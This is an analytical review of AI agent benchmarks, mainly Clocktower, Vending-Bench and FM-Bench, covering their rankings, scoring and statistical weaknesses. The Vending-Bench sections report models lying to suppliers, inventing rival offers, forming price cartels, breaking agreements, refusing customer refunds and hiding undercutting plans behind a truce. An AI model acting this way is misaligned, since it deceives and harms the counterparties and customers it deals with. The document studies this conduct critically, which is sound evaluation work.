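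The two Clocktower rankings place GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6 in opposite orders. In Patel's results, as Blanco reports them, GPT-5.4 is about 150 points below Opus 4.6. In Clocktower Radio's ranking, GPT-5.4 at its low setting is 64 points above Opus 4.6, though that lead is within the margin of error. Different harnesses, reasoning settings or opponents could explain the reversal.

The harness affects how well models play. Clocktower Radio's *How It Works* reports that play improved across the board after the project made models consider several explanations of the evidence before acting. The harness also forces models to compress their memories, much as human players forget details. Clocktower Radio's change log (2026) shows that in March the project limited private messages to two recipients and let accused players speak first. If the ratings combine games from before and after such changes,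 they compare models that played under slightly different rules.

### What counts as evidence of a lie

Clocktower has an advantage over Diplomacy for studying deception. When the Demon claims to be the Investigator, researchers can use the game's records to show that the claim is false, without a judge. In Diplomacy, a promise about next turn's orders isn't true or false when a player makes it, so a researcher can't call it a lie without knowing what the player intended.

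Recording players' private reasoning makes it easier to judge their intentions in both games. Blanco reports that Patel's project has published 538 games with each player's full reasoning, so readers can check whether a trap was planned or accidental. This reasoning is better evidence than a judge's guess from messages and orders, although it may leave out some of what led to a model's choice.

In *Triadic Werewolf*, Mittal (2026) argues that when every clue points to a single hidden side, a model that is good with language can score well without working out what its opponents want. Mittal therefore adds a Jester to Werewolf as a third party. Clocktower's false information makes taking clues at face value less reliable, but the game still has only two sides.

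Making each team from copies of one model simplifies the measurement, because a win can be credited to that model rather than to a mixed team like those in Game Arena's Werewolf test. But copies may coordinate unusually well because they tend to think of the same plan. Patel's games therefore can't show whether Astra would coordinate as well with teammates that aren't copies of it.

Mixed groups have their own problem, since models may favor players from their own provider when they vote. In *Agent Island*, a game of persuasion and voting, GPT-5.5 was far ahead of 48 other models over 999 games. The game's designers examined whether models showed this bias in the final vote. If they do, adding more models from one company could help that company's finalists even if no model played better.

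Like Game Arena's Werewolf ratings, these rankings don't show how well a model would deceive people or detect their deception. *Evaluating Large Language Models in a Complex Hidden Role Game* (2025), a thesis on the game Secret Hitler, compared models with rule-based players and human games. It found that the models were better at conversation than at strategy.

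## Vending-Bench: a simulated shop, alone and against rivals

Talk also matters in Vending-Bench, where a model runs a simulated vending machine and must bargain with suppliers by email. But the score is an amount of money, so a model can be scored without opponents, and the score has no fixed maximum. Andon Labs, a San Francisco startup that tests AI agents, runs the benchmark in two forms. Each model runs its machine alone on the solo track, while in the Arena several models run machines at the same location and compete for the same customers.

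### A year with one machine

Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* sets out the current rules. The model starts with $500 and pays $2 a day for the vending machine. It searches the internet for wholesalers, negotiates prices with them by email, and orders goods, which arrive at a storage facility. It then moves items into the machine and sets their prices. Sales depend on the price, the season, the weather and the day of the week.

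A full year takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages, and a model writes 60 to 100 million tokens (word fragments). The score is the bank balance at the end of the year, usually averaged over five runs. Unsold stock doesn't count, so a model that keeps ordering in the last weeks wastes money.

Because of the daily fee, a model that did nothing would run out of money after 250 days and score zero. The simulation ends a run once the model has failed to pay the fee for more than ten days in a row. Any balance above $500 means the model made a profit.

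### Easy steps, long collapses

None of these steps is hard for a language model, and the first version was designed that way. Petersson (2025) reported in *Vending-Bench* that Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o3-mini made a profit in most runs, but that every model failed in some runs. A model would misread a delivery schedule or forget an order. Some then went into "meltdown" loops, in which they drifted far from the business, and rarely recovered.

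Petersson found no clear link between when a run failed and when the model reached the limit on how much text it can see at once, so running out of memory does not seem to explain the failures.

A later result suggests that memory can still matter. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that the model earned much less at its "Max" reasoning setting than at "High". At Max, it wrote about five times as many reasoning tokens, so the harness had to compress its history more than twice as often. Andon Labs suspects that the model forgot more as a result, but extra reasoning can also change a model's decisions in other ways. The forgetting explanation doesn't contradict Petersson, who looked at when failures happened within a run, not at how often a model lost its history. Claude Fable 5 earned about the same at every setting, according to Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench*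 (2026).

Version 2 came out in November 2025. Andon Labs based the changes on its experience with real machines and shops, such as the one in Anthropic's Project Vend. Some suppliers now quote absurd prices or switch the goods after agreeing on a deal. Deliveries arrive late, a trusted wholesaler can go out of business, and customers demand refunds. The model also gets better tools for notes and reminders.

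The changes made remembering easier and trading harder, which probably affects what the score measures. Andon Labs presents the benchmark as a test of long-term coherence, but reports that the best models both keep using their tools at a steady rate all year and buy at good prices. Once several models can keep up steady tool use, buying at good prices has to account for more of the gap between them.

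Negotiating lower prices from suppliers can greatly increase a model's profit. If a drink sells for $2.15, a model that buys it for $1.50 makes 65 cents, while one that buys it for 75 cents makes $1.40, more than twice as much. Claude Opus 4.7 negotiated prices about half as high as those Opus 4.8 accepted. A model could therefore earn twice as much as another without being any better at keeping track of a long task.

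### How high a balance can go

The best solo score has nearly tripled since version 2 appeared. The last column compares each record with $63,000, Andon Labs' estimate of what a good strategy could earn.

| Date | Model | Average final balance | Share of $63,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro | $5,478 | 9% |
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | $8,018 | 13% |
| By June 2026 | Claude Opus 4.7 | $10,937 | 17% |
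| July 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 | 18% |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 | 25% |

The company calculated the $63,000 by taking the most profitable product that models had found in early runs and assuming that a good negotiator could buy it at half price. It also allowed about two months for working out how best to stock the machine, which left 302 days at about $206 a day. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*, a short description of the benchmark, concludes from this estimate that even top models reach only a small fraction of skilled human performance. That conclusion is too strong, because the estimate doesn't come from people playing the game. A skilled person might fail to get the assumed discount, or might find a better product.

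The benchmark is still far from saturated. On the September leaderboard, GPT-6 Astra is $6,468 ahead of the fifth-placed model, Grok 4.6. The leaderboard gives a margin for each score (±$1,074 for Astra and ±$1,604 for Grok) without defining it. Even if these margins are standard errors, the gap is more than three times its own standard error.

The order among close models is much less certain. Opus 5 set its record with a lead of $245 over Opus 4.7, with margins of ±$2,094 and ±$1,181. Under any usual reading of those margins, that lead is too small to rank one above the other. Astra's lead over Opus 5 is $4,333. If the margins are standard errors, that lead is 1.8 times its standard error and could just possibly be due to chance. If they are standard deviations across five runs, it is about four times its standard error and almost certainly real.

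Andon Labs fits a straight line through the successive records and finds a rise of $822 a month. At that rate, models would reach $63,000 in a little under five years. The line fits very well (R² = 0.95), but almost any series of records will lie fairly close to a rising line, because records can only go up. Records also rose more than twice as fast from July to September as the line predicts.

Vending-Bench scores have a maximum even though they are measured in dollars. One machine in one place can hold only so many goods and attract only so many customers, so at some point better decisions will stop producing more money. That limit is unknown, whereas the maximum on an exam is 100%, apart from errors in the answer key. If Vending-Bench scores stopped rising at $30,000, nobody could tell from the scores alone whether the models had reached the limit of the simulation or of their own ability.

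Solo balances, like exam percentages, can be compared from year to year as long as the simulation hasn't changed. Newer models don't always earn more. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 5.5 averaged $9,235, less than Opus 5, and that Claude Fable 5.1 averaged only $5,422. But Grok's balance rose from $35 with version 4.3 to $10,537 with version 4.7.

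### Sharing the customers

In the Arena, each model has its own vending machine and bank account. The models can email each other, trade goods and send money, but each is scored individually. They know that their rivals are AI models but see only human pseudonyms. Customers almost always choose the cheapest option, so a high price that would only reduce a model's sales on the solo track can eliminate its sales in the Arena.

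TechFeed, a Japanese technology site, gives approximate final balances for the July 2026 Arena round: $7,400 for GPT-5.6 Sol, $7,000 for Claude Opus 5 and $3,200 for Kimi K3. On the solo track, Opus 5 led Sol by $11,182 to $9,619. Some press accounts confuse the two tracks. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026) presents the $11,182 as a competitive result, although Opus 5 earned it alone and came second in the Arena.

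The change of order between the solo track and the Arena is uncertain because the solo lead is smaller than the margin given with Opus 5's score, and the Arena lead is only about $400 over six games. An earlier pair of models gives somewhat better evidence that the order can change. GPT-5.5 made more money than Opus 4.7 when they competed in the Arena, even though its solo average was $3,413 lower. One possible reason is that the solo track mainly rewards buying cheaply, while the Arena also rewards reacting quickly to a rival's prices.

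In September, Andon Labs ran three newer models on both tracks, with six solo runs per model and four Arena games among the three:

| Model | Solo | Arena | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | $10,530 | −27% |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | $7,930 | −25% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | $8,094 | −12% |

GPT-6 Sol won three of the four games. Andon Labs says the Arena results matched the solo results, which is true of first place. The other two models swapped places, but they were only $164 apart after four games, so their order in the Arena means very little.

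These balances can't show whether Opus 5.5 is a better competitor than Opus 5, which made about $7,000 in July, because a model's balance depends on its rivals. Unlike poker, the Arena isn't zero-sum. Three sellers who keep prices high can all do well, and a price war can leave all three with little money. To make its rounds comparable, the Arena would need a fixed reference point, such as a scripted seller in every game, like the unmodified AI in Civilization V CivBench.

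### One cent below the agreed price

In the best-known episode of the July round, the models were all buying drinks at $1.50 a bottle, and GPT-5.6 Sol suggested that nobody sell below $2.15. When the others agreed, Sol cut its own price to $2.14 (TechCrunch, quoted in Reece, 2026).

*Клод Опус 5 став "безжальним", керуючи торговельним автоматом* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian version of the same story, recounts that Opus 5's water sales fell to zero overnight. Opus 5 accused Sol of manipulation but chose not to report it, then lowered its own price to $2.14. Sol asked the management to punish Opus 5 for breaking the agreement. The management answered every complaint with the same noncommittal message and never intervened.

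The agreement was fragile because each seller could make more money by slightly undercutting the others. Suppose three sellers share a fixed number of customers each day, and everyone buys from the cheapest machine. At $2.15, each seller gets a third of the sales and makes 65 cents per bottle. A seller who alone drops to $2.14 gets every sale and makes 64 cents per bottle, which almost triples that seller's daily profit.

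Whether undercutting the others is profitable over a year depends on how they respond. If they started a price war that wiped out everyone's profit, the extra 42 cents from the first day would cover only about two days of lost profit. If they just match the new price, the three share the market again and the cheat loses a third of a cent per bottle. Opus 5 matched the price. This mild response leaves undercutting just as tempting the next time, which a one-day test couldn't show.

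TechFeed reports that Opus 5 broke 11 agreements, Sol two and Kimi K3 one. Opus 5 dropped one deal with Kimi K3 and didn't tell it for a week. In another price war, Opus 5 offered a truce while planning, in its private reasoning, to keep undercutting rivals on the most profitable products. It also went into wholesale unprompted and offered rivals bulk discounts if they followed its retail prices.

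Opus 5 turned down one price floor because such a deal could violate the Sherman Act, the American law against cartels, but it later proposed similar arrangements itself. By Andon Labs' count, it proposed or joined price cartels in all six of its Arena games.

### Does misconduct pay?

The balance doesn't record how a model earned its money. A dollar saved by finding a better supplier counts the same as a dollar saved by lying to one. If lies and broken promises bring in money, a model could rise in the ranking by becoming less honest.

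Opus 4.8 seems to illustrate the problem. Andon Labs found none of the deception or power-seeking it had seen in other recent Claude models, although Opus 4.8 took part in some price cartels. The model earned much less than earlier Opus and Sonnet models on the solo track, and lost to GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 in the Arena.

But most of its losses had little to do with honesty. Opus 4.8 sent about thirty times as much money to fraudulent wholesalers as Opus 4.7 did, and in one run it paid more than $9,000 for a worthless "membership". It often left its machine mostly empty. In the Arena, it priced Coke well above its rivals and kept it there after sales stopped, on the theory that it was building a premium brand. Only its weak bargaining could plausibly result from honesty, because a model that won't invent a competing offer has one less way to push a price down.

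Across models, conduct and solo earnings don't line up in any simple way:

| Model | Solo balance | Conduct, as Andon Labs reports it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 | Never lied |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | Lied to suppliers and kept goods it hadn't paid for |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 | Invented rival offers and joined cartels in the Arena |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | Lied to suppliers and rivals and refused most refunds |
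| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | Lied to suppliers and refused refunds, but never colluded |

The most profitable model in the table is also the most honest, so a high score doesn't require lying. Collusion didn't guarantee success. Andon Labs reports that Claude Fable 5 was the only model to start a price agreement in five Arena games against GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8, and it finished last.

Comparing different models can't show whether misconduct is profitable, because a very capable honest model may earn more than a less capable liar. It is better to compare the same model with and without the lie, and by that comparison misconduct is sometimes profitable. Andon Labs describes a run in which Opus 5.5 was paying $1.35 per soda but told a new supplier it was paying $1.00, a price it had asked for and been refused. The new supplier matched the false price, cutting the cost per soda by 26%. An honest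 request might also have produced a discount, so this one run can't show how much of the saving came from the lie.

Refusing refunds looks bad but saves a model little money. According to TechRepublic, Opus 5 refunded its customers $8.54 over six Arena games, while GPT-5.6 Sol refunded $655 and still won. Sol's refunds come to about $109 per game, or 1.5% of its final balance. Matching them would have cost Opus 5 about $108 more per game, which is small next to what a model gains by buying well. But the simulation gives a model no reason to pay refunds, and in one run Opus 5 reasoned that ignoring refund emails would save money and carried no clear penalty.

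Andon Labs could measure how much a model earns by lying if it ran the same model twice, once with an added rule against lying to suppliers and customers, and compared the two balances. Researchers could also replay a single negotiation many times, with and without the invented offer, as Duffy and colleagues did with moments from Diplomacy.

### Following instructions in a simulation

One defense of the models is that they did as they were told. Their instructions include the sentence "You will be judged solely on your bank account balance", and no real customer lost any money. On this view, a model that fixes prices in Vending-Bench is playing well, like someone who bluffs in poker or breaks an alliance in Diplomacy. People don't generally treat those moves as moral failings, because the players have accepted a game that allows them.

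The models sometimes reason this way too. Opus 4.8 considered whether rivals might report it for collusion, concluded that the simulation allowed price coordination, and went ahead with it. Andon Labs notes that the model often recognizes that it is in a simulation.

This reply answers the claim that the results prove a model would cheat real customers, but it explains less about why models with the same goal behave so differently. Opus 5.5 considered collusion about thirty times and rejected it every time, while Opus 5 colluded in every game. Their different rivals may account for part of the contrast, but a bare instruction to make money evidently doesn't force a model to collude.

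The models sometimes treat legal and ethical rules as binding even in the simulation. Fable 5 called price-fixing "unethical and illegal, even in a simulation", but later in the same run considered presenting a price agreement as "market stabilization". It refused to commit insurance fraud, even when Andon Labs tried to get it to. Andon Labs speculates that Fable 5 avoids misconduct that is easy to detect, regardless of how much harm it would do.

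Good behavior is just as hard to interpret. When Opus 4.8 rejected a dishonest plan, it usually seemed to be avoiding a penalty built into the simulation, whereas the older Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave ethical reasons. Both models can complete a test without misconduct, but Opus 4.8 might behave worse in a real shop where nobody appeared to be checking.

Lukas Petersson, who heads Andon Labs, argues that a model's behavior isn't harmless just because the model knows it is in a simulation. According to TechFeed, he reasons that people can tell a video game from real life, but nobody has established that models can tell a benchmark from real work as reliably. This is a good reason to study how models behave in the simulation, though it doesn't establish how often they would behave the same way outside it.

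Vending-Bench gives firmer evidence of lying than Diplomacy does, because a statement about what a supplier charged is already true or false when the model makes it. Andon Labs counts a false price as a lie only if the true price was in the text the model could see, or if the model's reasoning shows that it made the number up. In one case, Opus 5.5 multiplied the prices it had paid by about 0.79 and told a new supplier that it had paid the resulting amounts. The rule excludes honest mistakes, but it will miss some lies told after the true price is no longer in the text the model can see.

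Evaluators should score a model's conduct as well as its balance. Examples alone don't show how common a behavior is, and the published counts come from few runs. In other business simulations that Andon Labs uses internally, Fable 5 formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs and Opus 4.8 in 4 of 12. If the two models were equally prone to collude, a gap at least that large would still occur by chance about one time in ten.

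### Few runs in a closed shop

Small samples also weaken the money scores, partly because runs are expensive. A simulated year of Vending-Bench costs $104 with GPT-6 Sol, $476 with Opus 5.5 and $810 with GPT-6 Astra, before any discount for repeated text. Five runs with Astra cost about $4,000. Andon Labs would need twenty runs to halve the margin of error, at about $16,000. Twenty runs with Sol would cost about $2,100, so price alone doesn't explain why its score rests on six runs.

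Outsiders also can't check much of this, because the environment is closed and the Arena has no technical report explaining how customers choose between machines or how much results vary between games. An error in the simulated demand could favor one pricing style for months without anyone outside the company noticing.

Keeping the environment closed makes it harder for models to learn it in training. But Andon Labs' blog posts and the press coverage already reveal much about it, including that the management never intervenes. A future model trained on them would start with information that Opus 5 had to discover during play.

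Several groups released open business simulations in 2026, including YC-Bench, CEO-Bench, CoffeeBench, MerchantBench and E-Commerce Bench. Because they are open, other researchers can inspect the rules and repeat the runs. MerchantBench also found that a long run doesn't necessarily test long-range planning, which matters for Vending-Bench.

This could easily happen with a vending machine. After a model has found a cheap, reliable supplier, most weeks look alike. It checks the stock, reorders what has sold and collects the cash. A model that never thought more than two weeks ahead might do this very well for a year, until it had to decide when to stop ordering. The first weeks are more demanding, because money spent on a bad supplier isn't available for a good one. Testing a simple script that always restocks the best sellers from the cheapest known supplier would show how much of the score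 this routine can earn. If the script made $10,000, most of the scores on the leaderboard would be evidence of steady work rather than foresight.

A profit score can also rank models badly if the test is too short. In December 2026, Andon Labs published results from a test in which three models each started five online businesses, with $1,000 of real money for each (Faisal, 2026, *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours*). All 15 businesses lost money. GPT-6.2 Astra ranked first, with an average loss of $89, even though it hadn't sold anything.

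In Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, Claude Fable 5.2 made 11 sales but lost an average of $203 per business, so it ranked lower. A model that spent nothing would have beaten both. New businesses usually spend before they earn, and 77 hours left little time to earn the money back. Vending-Bench runs for a simulated year, which is long enough for an early investment to return a profit, and its $2 fee means that a model that does nothing loses money.

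## FM-Bench: twenty years of football management

*FM-Bench* (Wang, Gao and colleagues, 2026) puts a language model in charge of a football club for 20 simulated years. A club that invests in its youth academy may wait years for the benefit, because the players arrive weak and mature slowly, whereas a good decision about a vending machine brings results within weeks.

FM-Bench runs the same game in two ways. On the solo track, one model competes against 15 scripted clubs. In the shared world, 15 models and one script run the 16 clubs in one league. The rules, tools and harness are identical, so the comparison comes close to isolating the effect of competing against other models.

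### Running the club

Every club starts with the same stadium, the same reputation and 100 million credits to spend on a squad from a shared pool of players. A season has 30 rounds of matches. The game pauses on 13 fixed dates each season, such as the opening of the transfer window or the arrival of new youth players. It also pauses when an event calls for a decision, such as an injury or a rival's offer. Over 20 years, the game pauses roughly 340 to 400 times for decisions.

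At each stop, the model can use 26 tools. Twelve return information about the squad, the finances or the market. Others set the lineup, bid for players, offer contracts or start building work, and one advances the game to the next stop. The model can make at most 30 queries and ten negotiation moves per stop.

Each stop is a new conversation. The harness gives the model a status report, the events since the last stop and the model's last ten actions. The model can also look up the results of past seasons. Its reasons and plans carry over only if it has written them in a notebook, which the harness shows it at every stop.

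The game hides much of what a manager would like to know. The model sees a range for each player's ability instead of the true value, and it can't see the lowest price a seller would accept. Bidding upward from a very low offer is risky because the seller raises the price for a buyer whose bids it has rejected. If several clubs want the same player, they submit sealed bids, and the losers don't learn the winning price.

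The board can fire a manager who does badly. A model that loses its job or goes bankrupt may start again up to three times, but each restart takes 20% off its final score.

### What the score rewards

For a model that completes all 20 years without a restart, the score is

Score = 18 ln(1 + H/60) + 10 ln(1 + V/40) + 6 ln(1 + M/80)

Here ln is the natural logarithm. H is the number of honors points, and a league title earns 100. V is the amount the manager has added to the club's net worth, and M is the squad's value, both in millions. If V is negative, the second term is subtracted instead.

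A club with 600 honors points, 400 million in added value and a squad worth 320 million scores about 76.8: 18 ln 11 = 43.2 for honors, 10 ln 11 = 24.0 for added value and 6 ln 5 = 9.7 for the squad. Doubling the honors to 1,200 adds only about 11.6 points.

The score uses logarithms, so a model can't win on one strength alone. A club's first title is worth 17.7 points and its second 8.7, but its twentieth is worth only 0.9. The score also discourages hoarding, since cash beyond three times the annual wage bill counts at only 30% of its value.

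### Fifteen models, an oracle and six beginners

Wang and colleagues ran each model on three seeds, which are numbers that fix the random events in a world. The table gives a selection of the solo results, with the standard deviation across seeds:

| Player | Solo score |
|---|---|
| Oracle script | 95.54 ± 4.68 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 90.94 ± 5.20 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 88.49 ± 0.15 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 86.66 ± 1.20 |
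| GPT-5.6 Sol | 86.40 ± 2.53 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 79.15 ± 2.67 |
| Best human (one game) | 74.64 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 36.90 ± 22.73 |
| Careful script | 17.05 ± 12.34 |
| Doing nothing | −0.90 ± 1.86 |
| Random actions | −17.21 ± 2.45 |

All 15 models completed the 20 years on every seed, while the ordinary scripts usually didn't. Even the careful script, which keeps wages under control and renews young players' contracts, scored far below the weakest model. Vending-Bench has no scripted baseline.

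The human results are harder to use because they compare models only with beginners. Six people who had never seen the game played it once each, and the board fired four of them for good. The best player spent ten hours on the game and scored about as much as Gemini 3.5 Flash, which came 13th of the 15 models. An experienced player of football management games might do much better after a few practice runs.

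The oracle, which serves as an upper anchor, is a script that can read the game's hidden state, including every player's true ability and the lowest price each seller would accept. It acts through the same 26 tools as the models. Its score indicates how much good information helps, but a better planner with the same information could beat it.

Fable 5 reached 95% of the oracle's score without seeing any hidden information. Wang and colleagues still argue that the benchmark is not saturated, because none of the three terms has a cap and the best scores are only about two-thirds of a theoretical bound of 145. To reach that bound, a club would have to win all 20 titles, add 10 billion credits to its value and fill its squad with players of maximum ability. The game doesn't contain enough obtainable money or enough such players, so the gap between the best scores and 145 is a poor measure of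 how much scores can still improve.

The honors term leaves very little room for improvement. On seed 1, Fable 5 collected 1,400 honors points, which are worth 57.5 points of score, while twenty titles would be worth 63.7. A better manager could still make more money, but doubling the value added brings at most 6.9 points. A score without a cap can therefore stop distinguishing between strong players, because large differences between clubs become small differences in points.

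Because of this compression, scoring 95% as high as the oracle doesn't mean achieving 95% of its results. If the whole 4.6-point gap came from value added, the oracle would have added nearly 60% more value than Fable 5. But with three seeds, the gap has a standard error of about four points, so the oracle's lead may be partly luck.

The solo track still separates good models from bad ones, but it is close to saturation near the top, where second and fourth place are only 2.1 points apart. The models tested date from July 2026, before GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2. Stronger scripted opponents would help by preventing a model from winning the title almost every year. More seeds would also help, and they are affordable at $18 to $191 per run.

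### How soon the order settles

Wang and colleagues argue that a shorter game would have ranked the models differently. On seed 1, the rank correlation between the year 5 and final rankings is 0.19, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. By year 15, it is 0.78. DeepSeek V4 Pro led after years 5 and 10 but finished 12th.

Both correlations are imprecise because they are based on only 15 models. *Beyond Static Leaderboards* (2026) calculates the uncertainty of several published rank correlations. For example, a correlation of −0.13 among 13 models has a 95% interval of about −0.64 to 0.45. The same method gives 95% intervals of −0.36 to 0.64 for the year-5 correlation and 0.45 to 0.92 for year 15.

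Some increase over time is also automatic, because a title won in year 8 still counts in year 20. *Rome Wasn't Built in One Turn* (2026) describes this effect in Freeciv, where the rank correlation between the current scoreboard and the final score reaches 0.98 late in the game because the components of the current score persist to the end.

A larger problem is that the final ranking on one seed is partly luck. If late changes in the ranking show which models are better, seed 1's year-20 ranking should predict the results on the other two seeds better than its year-5 ranking does. Readers can check this from the published scores, since each model's three-seed average and seed-1 result give its average on the other two.

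| Order on seed 1 after | Correlation with final order on seed 1 | Correlation with average final score on the other two seeds |
|---|---|---|
| Year 5 | 0.19 | 0.63 |
| Year 10 | 0.48 | 0.87 |
| Year 15 | 0.78 | 0.74 |
| Year 20 | 1 | 0.63 |

The year-5 order predicted the results in the other worlds as well as the year-20 order did, and the year-10 order predicted them best. Chance could explain the differences within the last column, but there is no evidence in these figures that playing the second ten years made the ranking more reliable. DeepSeek V4 Pro, which dropped from first to 12th on seed 1, had the sixth-best average on the other two seeds. Grok 4.5 finished third on seed 1 and had the ninth-best average on the other two.

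For a fixed budget, four five-year games might therefore rank the models better than one twenty-year game. This can't be tested with the seed-1 figures, because a model that knows it has 20 years may spend early on facilities and score lower after five years than it would in a five-year game. Evaluators would have to run separate five-year games whose length the models know.

On tasks with a fixed goal, stopping runs early seems to change agents' rankings little. *EarlyEval* (2026) predicts from the first part of a run whether an agent will succeed, and ends runs whose outcome looks clear. On SWE-bench Verified and two other sets of agent tasks, the rankings with and without early stopping had a correlation of 0.959 to 0.994. Errors in predicting single runs can average out in these rankings because they combine many separate tasks, which a football season does not provide.

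The evidence is more mixed for open-ended work. *Long-Horizon Scaling* (Zheng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studied two benchmarks in which agents keep improving a solution. Models with similar early scores sometimes made very different gains later, but curves fitted to the early part of the runs could predict the later average scores.

### A team that ran out of players

A long game can also expose failures that don't appear in a short one, whether or not the extra length changes the ranking. In *FromPitch2Board*, Zang (2026) built a second football benchmark and had one agent, DeepSeek V4 Pro in the Claude Code harness, manage clubs for ten seasons. Its average rose from 70.1 league points in the first season to 85.4 in the third, then fell to 47.1 by the sixth. In the tenth season, the agent finished slightly below a simple script.

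The club had run short of players. Its squad shrank from an average of 22.6 players after the second season to 12.3 after the fifth, mainly because contracts expired. The game has no tool for renewing contracts, and the agent couldn't see when they would end. It could have bought replacements, but over nine seasons it bought about 16 players, sold about 21 and lost about 25 to expired contracts.

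A one-season test would not have shown this collapse. It is unclear how much of the collapse was due to the model. A careful manager would notice a shrinking squad even without seeing contract dates, but this agent kept no memory between decisions, so it may never have compared one season's squad with the last.

Zang also ran four combinations of model and harness for three seasons. The combination that led in the first season was last by the third, though its first-season lead of 2.8 points had a standard error of 2.5. The gap between that combination and the eventual leader shifted by 9.0 points, with a standard error of 3.7. These results are better evidence than the ranking on one FM-Bench seed, because they come from 32 matched games per combination.

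Even a real decline over time doesn't show that later decisions are harder. *Benchmarking the Residual* (Peng, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) points out that a longer task may just contain more work, and so more chances for ordinary mistakes. It proposes measuring an agent's success on short, separate stages, using that to predict its success on the whole task, and comparing the prediction with the actual result.

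Evaluators could save football clubs at the start of many different seasons and have each model run each one for a single year. If the models that did best in these single years also did best over 20, the long game would add little except more data about the same skill. If a model did well in single years but badly over 20, the problem would be in what it carries from one year to the next.

### Sixteen clubs in one league

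All 15 models scored lower in the shared world than on the solo track. Some of them fell much further than others:

| Model | Solo average | Solo place | Shared world | Shared-world place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 90.94 | 1 | 76.26 | 1 |
| Muse Spark 1.1 | 83.19 | 5 | 62.47 | 2 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 79.15 | 9 | 52.09 | 3 |
| MiniMax-M3 | 68.37 | 14 | 44.78 | 7 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 88.49 | 2 | 39.72 | 9 |
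| GPT-5.6 Terra | 86.66 | 3 | 38.44 | 10 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 74.59 | 13 | 0.21 | 15 |

Lower scores are to be expected in the shared world, because a league awards only one title a year and the scripted clubs on the solo track are easy to beat. Kimi K2.6 collected 1,440 honors points on seed 1 of the solo track and 80 in the shared world. That difference alone lowered its score by 42.7 points, which was most of its total drop. *Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce* (2026) reports a similar pattern in Vending-Bench Arena, where nine of twelve models earned less than they did alone.

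On the solo track, each of the four highest-scoring runs ended with a streak of league titles. In the shared world, ten different models won the title, and the defending champion kept it only 2 times out of 19. Wang and colleagues attribute this to rivals that adapt and bid good players away from the leader.

Equally good managers would produce a similar pattern without adapting. If the champion were drawn at random from 16 clubs every year, a 20-year league would have 11 or 12 different champions on average, and a champion would retain the title about once. The observed figures are close to that. To tell the two explanations apart, researchers could count how many players a champion loses to rivals after winning, or fill the league with 16 copies of one script and see whether the title still rotates.

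Winning the league isn't the same as scoring well, either. Fable 5 won only four titles and spent years in the middle of the table while its club grew richer. Gemini 3 Flash was top of the league after five years, but its club had a slightly negative net worth. The board later fired it twice, and it finished 13th.

### Luck or competition?

Models in the shared world face different opponents than in the solo track and also play in a different game world. The solo games use seeds 1, 1024 and 2026, while the shared world uses seed 7, and Wang and colleagues ran it only once. If a model does worse in the shared world, the cause may be its rivals or bad luck.

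The published figures suggest that luck could explain much of the difference between the solo and shared-world rankings. The rank correlation between the models' solo averages and their shared-world order is 0.58. Within the solo track, where the opponents are always the same scripts, the rank correlation between the final order on seed 1 and the average on the other two seeds is 0.63. Changing the world alone therefore reorders the models about as much as changing both the world and the opponents.

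Kimi's fall from second to ninth and DeepSeek's rise from ninth to third are therefore weak evidence about which models perform well against competition. The scoring adds uncertainty because a title raises the score most for a club that has won little. DeepSeek had 200 honors points and would have come seventh with 100 fewer, the equivalent of one title. Kimi would have come sixth with 100 more. Fable 5's first place is more convincing, since it led by almost 14 points and also came first on the solo track.

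Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the shared world was run only once and say small gaps in it should count as ties. A clean comparison needs solo games on seed 7 and shared worlds on several seeds.

Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) made such a comparison with a shorter game in *ERPBench*. Six models each ran a simulated cereal manufacturer for six rounds on each of 100 problems, which had fixed starting conditions and a fixed random seed. Each model played every problem twice, once against five scripted firms and once against the other models.

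Of the six models, Gemini 3.1 Pro had the lowest average company value against the scripts and the highest in the shared market. On the same 100 problems, it gained 94.5 million on average, far more than chance would produce. DeepSeek V4 Flash ranked first against the scripts and second in the shared market. Competition can therefore change which model is best, at least in this game.

The results for single problems are less clear. The same model won both versions of only 21 problems, and the average rank correlation between the two versions was 0.182. But Zhang and colleagues would need to run the scripted version twice to find out how often the same model wins both times. If a rerun produced the same winner on only 30 problems, chance would account for most of the disagreement between the two versions.

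Yan, Huo and colleagues (2026), in *CEO Arena*, measured how each model affects its rivals. Eight models ran companies in one market for 500 simulated days. The researchers then replaced one model with a fixed script, keeping the company and seed the same, and ran the market again. They repeated the whole set of games on three seeds and reran one seed twice more.

GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol made the most money. On average, the eight companies together ended $467,000 better off when Astra replaced the script and $90,000 worse off when Sol did. Astra's effect was positive on all three seeds, while Sol's was positive on some and negative on others.

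Most effects of one model on another were too unstable to interpret. Of the 56 possible pairs, only four showed an average effect larger than its standard deviation across five runs. A 16-club league that ran once can't reliably show whether a particular rival hurt a particular model.

### Habits of the better managers

Wang and colleagues also looked for habits that go with high scores. The clearest was cutting back on long-term projects near the end of the game, when a new academy no longer has time to benefit the club. Fable 5 went from 2.4 projects per season to 0.8 in the last four years, while Gemini 3.5 Flash went from 2.4 to 3.3 and was still building in year 19.

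| Habit | Rank correlation with score |
|---|---|
| Increasing long-term projects near the end | −0.58 |
| Holding a large share of wealth in cash | −0.50 |
| Renewing contracts early | +0.45 |
| Using more tokens | −0.19 |

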